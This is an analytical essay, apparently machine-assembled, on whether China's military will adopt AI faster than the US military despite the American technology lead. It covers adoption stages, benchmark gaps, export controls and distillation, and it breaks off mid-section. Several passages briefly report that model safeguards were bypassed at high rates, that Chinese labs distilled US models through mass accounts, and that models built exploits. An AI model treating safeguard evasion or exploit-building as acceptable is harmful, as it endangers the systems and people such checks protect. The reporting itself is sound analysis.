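# Will China's military adopt AI faster than the United States military, despite the US lead in core technology?

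## The question, the two militaries and what adoption means

The United States and China have the world's two strongest artificial intelligence (AI) industries, and both countries' armed forces are trying to use AI. American companies build the most capable AI models and design the best of the chips that run them. But a military benefits only from the technology its own units have and use, so a country with somewhat weaker technology could benefit more by using it sooner. Some American officials and defense executives say China is already doing so. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), noted that claim in a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) and added that nobody can know which country is ahead, or in which applications.

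The question is hard to answer partly because people use "adoption" for things as different as a request for bids, a weapon on parade, a chatbot in an office and a targeting system in a war. Distinguishing them requires some background on the two militaries and the technology.

### How each military is commanded

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is China's main military force and includes a navy and an air force as well as ground troops. It belongs to the Communist Party, which controls it through the Central Military Commission under Xi Jinping. The commission oversees its own staff departments, the services that train and equip troops, and five regional theater commands that would run a war.

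The commission used to have seven members. On August 28, 2026, China's leaders removed two generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, leaving two active members, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). The party expelled both men in September. Zhang had been a vice chairman of the commission and Liu had headed its Joint Staff Department, which coordinates operations, according to Xinhua's official notice, *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026). The only general still serving beside Xi is Zhang Shengmin, who also helps run the military's internal discipline body. The party promoted him to its Politburo in October, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026).

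On the American side, "the Pentagon" means the Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025. The president, as commander in chief, sends orders for operations through the civilian secretary, currently Pete Hegseth, to the combatant commands, each of which covers a region or a function. The Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force recruit, train and equip the troops, and buy most of what they use. Congress provides the money and sets conditions on its use. The department has about three million military and civilian staff. *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that all of them now have access to commercial chatbots.

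The PLA has a single party hierarchy, while the Pentagon has many power centers that must each agree. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* says the central American difficulty is spreading a new tool across a federated organization without centralized political control. In theory, an order to adopt AI should move faster through the PLA, but it is less clear how well orders travel through a hierarchy that has just lost most of its top commanders.

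### Models, weights and computing capacity

An AI model is a program whose behavior comes from a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. A training process, not a programmer, sets these numbers by running the model on huge amounts of data. Large language models learn mostly from text and can answer questions, translate, summarize and write code. Computer-vision models learn from images and can pick out objects such as ships or vehicles.

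The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers use the model through the developer's service or under a contract. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. A military can therefore use a commercial open-weight model on a network with no link to the internet, as IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) explained. In May 2026 the PLA asked for comments on a project to run four Chinese model families (DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and models from MiniMax) entirely inside an internal military network.

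Computing capacity, or "compute," is the quantity and quality of chips a user can draw on. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount. Answering one user's question takes little, but the total grows with the number of users. A military can run short of computing capacity even when its country has plenty, because much of its data is secret. James Mazol, the Pentagon's deputy undersecretary for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that his department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centers (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

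The American advantage in the best models, advanced chips and computing capacity makes up the core technology lead.

### Three kinds of military AI

General assistants are chatbots and related tools for office work such as drafting, translating, searching and coding. The Pentagon offers them through its GenAI.mil portal. The PLA sought something similar in October 2024, when it asked for models from the Beijing company Zhipu to run on a military office network, according to IANS. Assistants can spread quickly because a mistake in a draft letter does little harm and the software is close to what any large company buys.

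Decision-support systems combine data from satellites, drones, radar and other sources, and propose assessments, targets or plans to a commander. The best-known American one is Palantir's Maven Smart System. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study of more than 9,000 AI-related PLA requests for proposals, found strong interest in such systems, partly because Chinese leaders hope the systems will make up for weaknesses they see in their own officers. The US military divides targeting into six steps: find the target, fix its location and identity, track it, choose the weapon and the moment, strike, and assess the damage. Most of the targeting requests in the study concerned the first three steps, so "AI targeting" in the Chinese evidence mostly means spotting and following targets. Decision-support systems are harder to adopt than chatbots because they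 need live data from many units, secure networks and officers who will act on the systems' proposals.

Uncrewed systems are drones and other vehicles with no person aboard, in the air, on land, on the water or under it. Remote operators steer some of them continuously, while others navigate or recognize targets by themselves. Many useful drones contain very little AI, so the number of drones a military has is a poor measure of its AI adoption. Factory output, training and spare parts often limit the use of these systems, and those limits have little to do with the quality of language models.

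The kinds of military AI overlap in places. For example, Probasco and colleagues found a PLA request for a system that would control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, which is decision support for uncrewed systems. Still, the obstacles differ enough that one military could lead in office chatbots and trail in drones, so a claim that one side adopts "military AI" faster is unclear unless it specifies which kind.

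### The stages of adoption

Adoption is the whole process from a first trial to a change in how a military fights. It has five stages, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

| Stage | What has happened | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | A laboratory, academy or unit tries a system out | Test reports, research papers, small short-term contracts |
| Purchase | The military commits money to a supplier | A contract award or a line in a budget |
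| Fielding | Ordinary units have a working system in their hands | Delivery records, security approval for a military network, sightings with regular units |
| Routine use | Those units rely on it in their normal work | Usage logs, surveys, accounts from users |
| Changed way of fighting | Units reorganize, retrain or plan differently because of it | New doctrine and staff structures, results in exercises or combat |

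A system need not pass through these stages in order. Maven already had about 50,000 users in January 2026, before Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg directed officials in March to make it a program of record, meaning a program with its own budget line and so with lasting funding. Organizations also sometimes buy and install software that few people use.

Four cases of the kind that turn up constantly in this debate show where the lines fall.

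In January 2026, a PLA notice asked for servers on which developers could work with DeepSeek and Qwen as part of an "intelligent command information system," according to IANS, which drew on a joint report by two US House committees. The notice shows that some office had a requirement and wanted bids, but not that a supplier delivered the servers, let alone that any command staff uses them. The committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. The request falls just short of purchase on the five-stage scale.

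An award notice would show that a request had led to a purchase. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counted 2,857 AI-related awards to 1,560 organizations in 2023 and 2024. But many purchases may be experiments. Most of the requests that Probasco and colleagues studied had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which they interpreted as a sign of prototyping.

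Even careful analysts confuse the stages of adoption. McFaul and Bresnick write in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that their findings show the PLA deploying commercial Chinese models, but also that procurement documents do not support comprehensive claims about PLA adoption. The second statement is better supported. One of their examples, a May 2025 request from a PLA research laboratory for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to support modeling work with DeepSeek and Qwen, is evidence of a planned experiment rather than deployment.

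China's military parade in September 2025 prominently featured uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The parade shows that somebody built these machines and that China's leaders want the world to see them. This is useful because Reuters, working from tenders, patents and research papers, could not establish that all the products it found existed. But the parade doesn't show whether the aircraft can fly a mission without a remote pilot, how many China has made, or whether a regular squadron has one. It is good evidence that China is experimenting with these systems, fair evidence that it is buying them, and weak evidence that it has fielded them.

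If an American clerk opens GenAI.mil every morning to draft letters and summarize regulations, that is stronger evidence of adoption than the server request or the parade drone, because it shows both fielding and routine use. But it shows them only for a general office assistant, and the clerk's brigade may plan and fight as it did before. There seem to be many such clerks. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports Mazol's statement that 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel "have used" the portal and that about half a million use generative AI nearly every day. The half million is the better measure of routine use because "have used" includes people who logged on only once, though Mazol offered the half-million figure as an impression.

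The last case is Maven, a targeting system used in war. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. If his account is right, the US military has fielded a decision-support system and used it routinely in war. There is also some evidence that its way of fighting changed, since Stanley said that operational users rebuild the targeting process around the software. His account doesn't show how many of those targets US forces would have struck without Maven, how many the system identified correctly, or what the strikes achieved. Stanley is also in charge of the Pentagon's AI, so he has an interest in presenting Maven as a success.

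### Speed, extent and benefit

Even when people agree on the stage of adoption, they confuse speed, extent and benefit. Speed is how fast a military moves through the stages, extent is how much of the force has reached a given stage, and benefit is whether the force fights better as a result.

GenAI.mil shows that adoption can be fast without being extensive. By Mazol's account, roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when the second Trump administration took office. Uptake was fast after the portal opened in December 2025, and about nine months later 57 percent of personnel had tried it, but daily users make up only about a sixth of the workforce. A military that starts from almost nothing can grow quickly and still trail one that started earlier and now grows slowly. The question of who will adopt faster is therefore separate from who has adopted more, though evidence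 for one is often offered as evidence for the other.

The extent of adoption also varies by function within a military. Stanley said that the Pentagon is "really good" at tactical uses but has yet to connect its supply and logistics data in the same way.

Adopting AI faster can even do a military harm. Researchers at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy have warned that a compact DeepSeek model, small enough for field use, sometimes gives unstable or high-risk tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Cheung and Lau (2025) report this warning in their survey of Chinese military writing, *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. A force that rushed such a model into its fire-control posts would be the faster adopter but might be worse off. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's article describes a similar hazard in the American push for speed,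 because opening up data across the department also gives spies and hackers more ways in.

### Why the evidence on the two sides is not alike

Most of the American evidence consists of officials' statements about how many people use a system. These statements bear directly on routine use, which is the stage that matters most for the question and the hardest to observe, but they come from people with a stake in the answer. Mazol and Stanley gave their figures at an industry conference while the department was asking Congress to fund new government-owned data centers. The figures also do not always agree. Harper's article put the total number of users at 1.7 million. One day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed the figure in its title to the Pentagon's top AI officer. The portal cannot have had more users in one week than in total, so either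 the officials are counting different things or one of them is wrong.

Evidence from China rarely shows the PLA using AI. According to Reuters, how widely China has deployed its newest weapons is a state secret. Outsiders rely on procurement notices, which show what the PLA wants or has bought; parades, which show what has been built; and military journals, which show what PLA researchers think. Observers inferred even the identities of the new theater commanders from their insignia and the seating at a Beijing meeting, according to The Star's *China's new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026).

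Each of these sources has its own distortion. The requests that Probasco and colleagues collected leave out everything classified and include no major weapons systems, and the PLA seems to publish them in good part to attract companies it has not worked with before. Such a sample will look experimental whatever the rest of the PLA is doing. Journal articles mix advocacy with real doubt. On a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day, Cheung and Lau found dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for DeepSeek-based tools. They judged adoption "nascent," with some pilots under way. The closest thing in their survey to an American-style usage claim came from a senior figure at a state aircraft design institute in Shenyang, who said his team was using DeepSeek. His team designs aircraft for the PLA but is not part of it.

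American figures probably overstate useful use, because they count logins and are announced by people who are proud of them. Open Chinese evidence overstates adoption where a request came to nothing and understates it where a program is secret, and outsiders can't tell which error is larger. Comparing thousands of PLA requests with 1.7 million American users sets what one military has asked for against how many people use the other's tools. A fair comparison would match Chinese requests with American requests, awards with awards, and combat use with combat use. For the later stages, outsiders often have no evidence about China, but that doesn't show that adoption hasn't happened.

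### The argument in four premises

The case that the PLA will adopt AI faster despite the American lead rests on four claims:

1. The core technology lead is too short, or matters too little for military uses, to decide the matter.
2. Technical leadership and speed of adoption can come apart.
3. China's buying system, doctrine and command put AI into units quickly.
4. The US military will stay slow.

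The first two claims make it possible that China's military will adopt AI faster than the US military. Whether that is likely depends on the other two claims both being true, because the PLA could adopt AI quickly and the Pentagon could still adopt it faster.

For language models, simple arithmetic shows how the pieces fit. Let the developer gap be the number of months by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones, and the fielding delay be the months between a model's release and its arrival with military users. PLA units then receive a given level of capability before American units do only if

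US fielding delay > developer gap + PLA fielding delay.

If, for illustration, the gap were six months and the PLA's delay three, the Pentagon would have to take more than nine months to fall behind. If the Pentagon took one month, the PLA would still be behind even with no delay at all. The Pentagon's current AI strategy sets a goal of roughly one month, which the Foreign Policy Research Institute's article quotes as "model parity in thirty days." The PLA's real delay is unknown, and the gap may be shrinking in places. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, concluded that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead no longer holds in critical areas of national security, especially cybersecurity. The inequality does not cover drones, where production matters more than the age of a model, or whether units use what they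 receive.

The strongest advocates of the view that China will adopt AI faster are three CSET researchers, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul. In a *Foreign Affairs* article, they described a PLA that is "not waiting for AI breakthroughs" and an American acquisition process that has long "moved at a glacial pace," according to Hvylya's *China's defense AI experiments move faster than the Pentagon can procure*. Their study of PLA requests concludes more narrowly that leading in the most advanced models does not guarantee that the US military will out-compete the PLA in deploying AI. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's article agrees that China's system is good at spreading technology and that the American failure has been in adoption rather than invention. But it argues that the new Pentagon strategy could let the United States leap ahead if officials enforce it.

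Bresnick also gives some of the best reasons for doubt. In his CEPA commentary, he points to China's dependence on foreign chips, uncertainty about whether the PLA has enough technically skilled people, and centralized decision-making that may keep it from using decision-support systems well. Pentagon officials dispute the fourth premise, citing their usage figures and Maven's record in Iran, although Mazol and Stanley both named a shortage of computing capacity as a serious constraint on going further.

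## How large the US technology lead is, and how much of it a military can use

The first premise is that the US lead in core technology will not determine which military adopts AI faster. Several groups have measured the lead in language models, with results ranging from about two months to about seven. The US lead in chips and computing capacity is larger and harder to express in months. How useful either lead is to a military depends on the task. A cyber unit may want the best model available, but a small drone could not carry the hardware to run it.

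### How far behind the best Chinese models are

The most recent measurement of the developer gap is about three months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that scores models from different years on one scale. For each major open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

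That figure changes daily. The gap was 64 days on November 4, when Moonshot published Kimi's weights, and it has grown by a day every day since. It will shrink again when a Chinese developer releases a better model. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out, and Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous flagship, was 95 days behind. Moonshot had already been selling access to K3.1 Pro since October 23 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A military that wants to run the model on isolated computers has to wait for the weights, unless the developer shares them privately.

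The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. So China leads the United States by about three months in models that anyone can download and run. That lead matters to the Pentagon wherever its users cannot reach a company's servers and the company will not install a closed model on military hardware.

Most of the other recent measurements concern cyber operations, particularly exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to break into a system. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks the gap in general ability, and its report *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, applies a similar index to cyber skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives results from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China relied on an American developer's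 tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai.

| Source | Date | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability: Kimi K3.1 Pro against public closed models | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability: average for the best open-weight models since January | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber skill: GLM-5.2 against closed models | 4 to 7 months |
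| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber skill: GLM-5.3 against closed models | 6 to 7 months |
| House Homeland Security Committee | November 2026 | Building complete exploits: GLM-5.3 against Anthropic's Mythos Preview | 5 months |

Much of the spread comes from which skill is measured, since a model can be close behind in general ability but far behind in a skill that a military cares about. Kimi K3 was about three months behind on Raschka's general index when Moonshot released it in July 2026. The same month, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how often it could produce a complete exploit when given a known flaw (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study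 shows*, 2026).

The gap also varies within cyber operations. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on a test of detecting flaws, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On the exploit-building benchmark that the two governments had used for Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0. AISI also found a smaller gap on short tasks than on long ones. Zhipu's earlier GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it on 70 short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack through a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI regards the long-attack result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

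The House committees concluded from GLM-5.3 that the assumed six-month margin had gone, while Epoch AI measured a gap of six to seven months for the same model. Both findings can be right because they rest on different measures. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic study that the committees drew on, reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, five months after Anthropic had announced the first model able to do so, Mythos Preview. That study timed the arrival of an ability. Epoch AI compared scores, and a model can acquire an ability while still using it less well than the model that had it first. The difference between five months and six or seven is also small, and it is hard to see why much policy should depend on it.

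Measures of the US lead that count only publicly available models, as Raschka's does, probably understate it somewhat. They leave out Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company released only to selected cyber defenders, and Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. But a military gains from a private model only if the developer shares it.

Public benchmarks may understate the gap by almost a factor of two, according to the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models*, which compared results on public and private benchmarks. If that correction applied to Raschka's figure of three months, the gap would be nearly six months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so one fixed set of tests cannot fairly rank models from several years. They still judge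 that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its business.

It is not clear that the gap is closing overall. Chinese models have gained ground in AISI's cyber tests, which showed a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. On general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

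If the PLA's delay is again three months, as an illustration, the inequality from the previous section implies that the Pentagon would fall behind only if its own delay exceeded six months with a three-month gap in models, or ten months with a seven-month gap. The lead in models is therefore long enough to keep the Pentagon ahead if it moves quickly, but not if it takes a year.

### Chips and computing capacity

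The American advantage in computing is bigger. Captain Kyle Dotterrer, a research scientist at the Army Cyber Institute, wrote for the Modern War Institute at West Point in March 2026 that the United States has "a commanding lead in installed infrastructure and investment volume." He put the number of data centers at more than 4,000 in the United States and roughly 400 in China, and said the largest American cloud companies spend five times as much as their Chinese counterparts. He was comparing the two countries, but C4ISRNET later reported this as a "commanding" lead of the US armed forces. Dotterrer also argued that the advantage is less decisive than it first appears.

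The number of data centers in a country roughly indicates its general computing infrastructure, but it is a poor measure of AI capacity, because one data center may host company websites on a few racks while another holds tens of thousands of AI chips. Shares of AI computing capacity are a better measure. Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?* estimates that American companies have 70 percent of the world total and Chinese companies have 10 percent, a ratio of seven to one. An investment firm's web page is a weak source, but its estimate at least concerns AI chips.

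Neither number measures what a military can use, as the Pentagon's shortage of computing capacity for classified work shows. Dotterrer was concerned about ships, aircraft and forward bases, which may lose their connection in a war and then have only their own chips. He also said that China has more than twice the US capacity to generate electricity and is adding capacity fifteen times faster, which would help it catch up if it had the chips.

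Washington has tried since October 2022 to keep those chips from China, and it tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. DeepSeek still trained its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to comply with the rules, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026). In December 2025 the White House allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. At the time, eighteen of the world's twenty largest clusters of AI chips relied mainly on chips of the same generation, according to Dotterrer, so China gained legal access to hardware close to what most American laboratories were using. Chips also reach China through smuggling. AEI's *AI competition with China continues to heat up* describes a 2026 House hearing at which the chairman of the select committee on China cited a $2.5 billion case.

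Chinese developers are nevertheless short of computing capacity. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computers, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026).

Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips remotely in data centers outside China. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule meant to stop companies from getting around the limits on physical shipments through third countries, according to its press release (BIS, 2026). Exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold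 is 12 million units of "total processing performance," BIS's measure for rating chips, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100s. Linked data centers count as one. Data centers that already provide this much have 90 days from November 19 to get a license. Because BIS sees a risk that buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand will pass chips on, the rule also requires licenses for shipments to those countries, with an exception for American companies.

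Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses remote access entirely, unnamed sources told The Business Times in November 2026. Slower releases could matter more for the PLA than the size of the gap on any one day. Suppose China depended on one laboratory, whose models were three months behind at release. With a new model every six months, the gap would grow from three months to nine between releases and average six. With one a year, it would grow from three months to fifteen and average nine. China has several competing laboratories, so the real effect would be smaller, unless the rule slows them all. It is too early to know how strictly BIS will enforce the rule or how many licenses it will grant.

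Export controls restrict training new models much more than running existing ones. The sixteen H100s that a PLA laboratory requested in May 2025 are about a fiftieth of the November threshold. Once a developer has published a model's weights, export controls can't undo the release.

The controls may have pushed Chinese developers toward AI that suits a military. Jin and colleagues counted how often developers copied public code repositories for language models to build on them. Around major American policy events, the weekly rate rose by 0.143 copies per repository for those associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted toward compressing models, running them more efficiently and putting them on small devices. The study shows that these changes coincided with the controls, but Chinese policy had favored open source before 2022,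 so the controls were at most one cause.

### How the PLA borrows from the frontier

The PLA can get much of the value of frontier AI without matching the frontier itself, because others do most of the development. The easiest way is to download a model, such as one of those already named in PLA notices. A user who hosts a model sends no data to its developer, and the developer cannot change or withdraw that copy. The developer's safeguards also do little to restrict its use. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time.

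The PLA can also use foreign models. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) judged that the PLA very likely uses models from Meta and OpenAI, as well as Chinese ones, for intelligence work. It cited PLA patent applications for methods of processing satellite images and producing reports from open sources. A patent application shows only that someone designed a method, so this is evidence of experimentation rather than fielding.

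Toner (2026), in testimony to the Senate, described distillation as prompting one AI model to generate outputs that can serve as training data for another. She cited a report by Anthropic that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. The House committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Moonshot has denied that it developed Kimi K3 this way. Distillation can narrow a gap, but it requires an existing model to learn from, so a developer that relied on it alone would always be behind.

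Military researchers have been doing the same on a smaller scale. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported for Reuters on a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. In one paper, researchers from PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber warfare unit in Beijing, described working with sensitive source code that they could not entrust to a commercial model in normal use. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that they could run inside military networks. The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems*, a more detailed version of the Reuters account, also describes researchers at North University of China, which has close ties to the weapons industry. They used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to produce training text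 for a system that sorts social media posts.

Both of these American models were small or old by their makers' standards. The Unit 96941 paper dates from 2025, when GPT-3.5 was more than two years old. This suggests the researchers were working on modest problems that didn't need a frontier model, though limited access may also have determined which models they used.

Some other cases in the Reuters review involve compressing models to run on smaller hardware, and The Citizen's account of them names no American model. In a 2024 paper, the PLA's National University of Defense Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model enough to run on a drone. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences did something similar for target recognition on tactical equipment, and tested it in simulated operations with drones, ships and uncrewed submarines. In both cases the PLA was shrinking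 its own large models for use in the field, and cutting off access to Claude or ChatGPT would do little to stop that.

### Which uses need a frontier model

Some people think the gap no longer matters. An expert quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI race won't be won by the best model* argues that once models are "good enough," the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster, has better operational data and connects them to command systems. On this view, a side that uses AI better can make up for a three-month deficit.

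The argument that a military needs only good-enough AI is convincing for tasks with a fixed standard, such as translating a document or summarizing a regulation. Chinese models have been good enough for these tasks for some time. The argument is less convincing where an opponent also uses AI, because how good a military's AI needs to be then depends on what the opponent has.

Cyber operations are the clearest case. Attackers and defenders look for the same flaws, and whoever finds one first can exploit or repair it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders early, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software in the five months before models of similar ability became widely available. But an attacker can do a lot of damage with a model that trails the frontier. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits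 before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. In September and October 2026 an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions with a Chinese penetration-testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports that the House committees cite. Frontier models matter most against well-defended targets, which are the ones militaries most want to attack and protect.

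Coding agents, which write and test software over many steps with little supervision, seem to depend less on having the best model. A report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the leading Chinese models of early 2026 at about 50 to 56 percent on a test of software engineering, 5 to 10 percentage points below their American rivals. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese technology site, published the report in translation. A software unit with the weaker model could still do most of the same jobs, but more slowly, because the model would fail more often and need more human help.

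Planning is harder to judge, because no public test compares models on military plans. A campaign plan involves many dependent steps, and the Chinese models fell further behind on AISI's simulated attacks as the task grew longer. However, AISI warns against using cyber tests to draw conclusions about other abilities. The Center for a New American Security judged that Chinese models can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that energy use and slow responses have kept the PLA from deploying them widely. If so, computing capacity holds the PLA back more than model quality does. Planning systems also need information that no developer supplies, such as where friendly units are, how much ammunition they have and how past operations went. The US military has far more data from real combat.

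The most advanced language models hardly matter for image recognition, navigation and guidance. Systems for these tasks have to run on the vehicle. A small drone has little power for a chip, cannot wait for a distant server to respond and may have no link to one. Running onboard matters most under jamming, when a remote pilot loses the video feed and satellite navigation becomes unreliable. The drone then has to use its camera to recognize the ground or the target and continue without a pilot. The National University of Defense Technology designed its compressed model to help with navigation and targeting when communications fail. Ships have more power, but they use specialized tools too. C4ISRNET, citing an official Chinese military website, reported that the Chinese frigate Qinzhou is getting an algorithm to cover blind spots in its air defenses.

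A lead in large models eventually reaches small ones, because a better large model can train a better small one. Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less. But that finding concerns language models, and a graphics card is far too big for most drones. A target recognizer's performance depends much less on a lead in large models than on whether its makers have enough pictures of the other side's ships and vehicles, taken in the weather and from the angles the drone will encounter.

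## Why the leader in a technology may be slower to adopt it

A country can lead in a military technology and still put it to use more slowly than a rival. Britain's navy was the first to fight with aircraft carriers, in the First World War, but it entered the Second with mostly obsolete ones. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues that the speed of adoption depends on how much a new way of fighting costs and how much a military must change to use it. The scholars Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe emphasize how widely the technology has spread through the country's economy. The two accounts give different reasons to expect the United States or China to move faster.

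### Cost and organizational change

Horowitz (2010) proposed adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power*. To adopt a major innovation, a military needs the money to buy or build the equipment, and it must be able to change its recruiting, training and operations to suit. The more money and reorganization an innovation requires, the more slowly it spreads. Equipment that also has civilian uses costs the military less.

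*Book Review*, a critique in the *Yale Review of International Studies*, recounts how Horowitz scored four innovations by their cost and how much reorganization they require. Carrier warfare scores high on both, and battleships fall in the middle. Nuclear weapons are expensive but require little reorganization, while suicide bombing is cheap but requires a lot. Expensive innovations tend to favor countries that are already powerful. Innovations that require reorganization give the first adopter a longer advantage, because rivals cannot buy a changed organization the way they can buy equipment.

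Kinds of military AI differ in how much money and reorganization they require. Office chatbots cost little per user and change little about how an office works. A decision-support system is cheap compared with a warship but requires far more reorganization than a chatbot. Small drones are also cheap, but a force that relies on them needs new units, training and supply lines. So for the uses closest to combat, reorganizing is most of the difficulty, and better models don't help much with it.

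Horowitz (2018) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that leaders in particular may struggle because reformers have trouble making the case for disruptive change in a military that already thinks it is the best. Old equipment can also hold a leader back. Albert Chavez's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* describes Horowitz's example of the dreadnought, a battleship so much better than earlier ones that it made them obsolete. Newer naval powers such as Germany eventually gained on Britain because they had no large, outdated fleet to rebuild or abandon.

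Both reasons concern a lead in military power, and neither implies that having the best technology slows a military down. Because the United States leads in both, it is easy to attribute any slowness in adoption to its technological lead instead of its military one.

The theory's weak point is its measure of organizational capacity. Horowitz looks at how narrowly a military defines its main task, how much it spends on experiments, and how old it is, counting from the last change of regime or the last major war it lost. *Book Review* objects that old organizations may have survived because they adapt well, and that the measure is so vague that one can end up inferring capacity from success. Critics in an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF argue that, for terrorist groups, size is a better guide to flexibility than age. It is also unclear how to score the two militaries, since that would require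 deciding, for example, whether Afghanistan counts as a major war that the United States lost. The theory is more useful for identifying obstacles to adoption than for predicting which military will adopt AI faster.

### How the Royal Navy lost its lead in carriers

Britain developed the aircraft carrier in about five years, largely to deal with German Zeppelins, according to *How They Got Planes On Ship* in Invention & Technology. Admiral Beatty planned to use carrier aircraft to attack the German fleet in harbor, but the new carrier Argus was still in sea trials when World War I ended. Tsukamoto writes in *Naval Air Operation*, a paper for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, that Britain then had an overwhelming advantage over the United States and Japan in the number and quality of its carriers.

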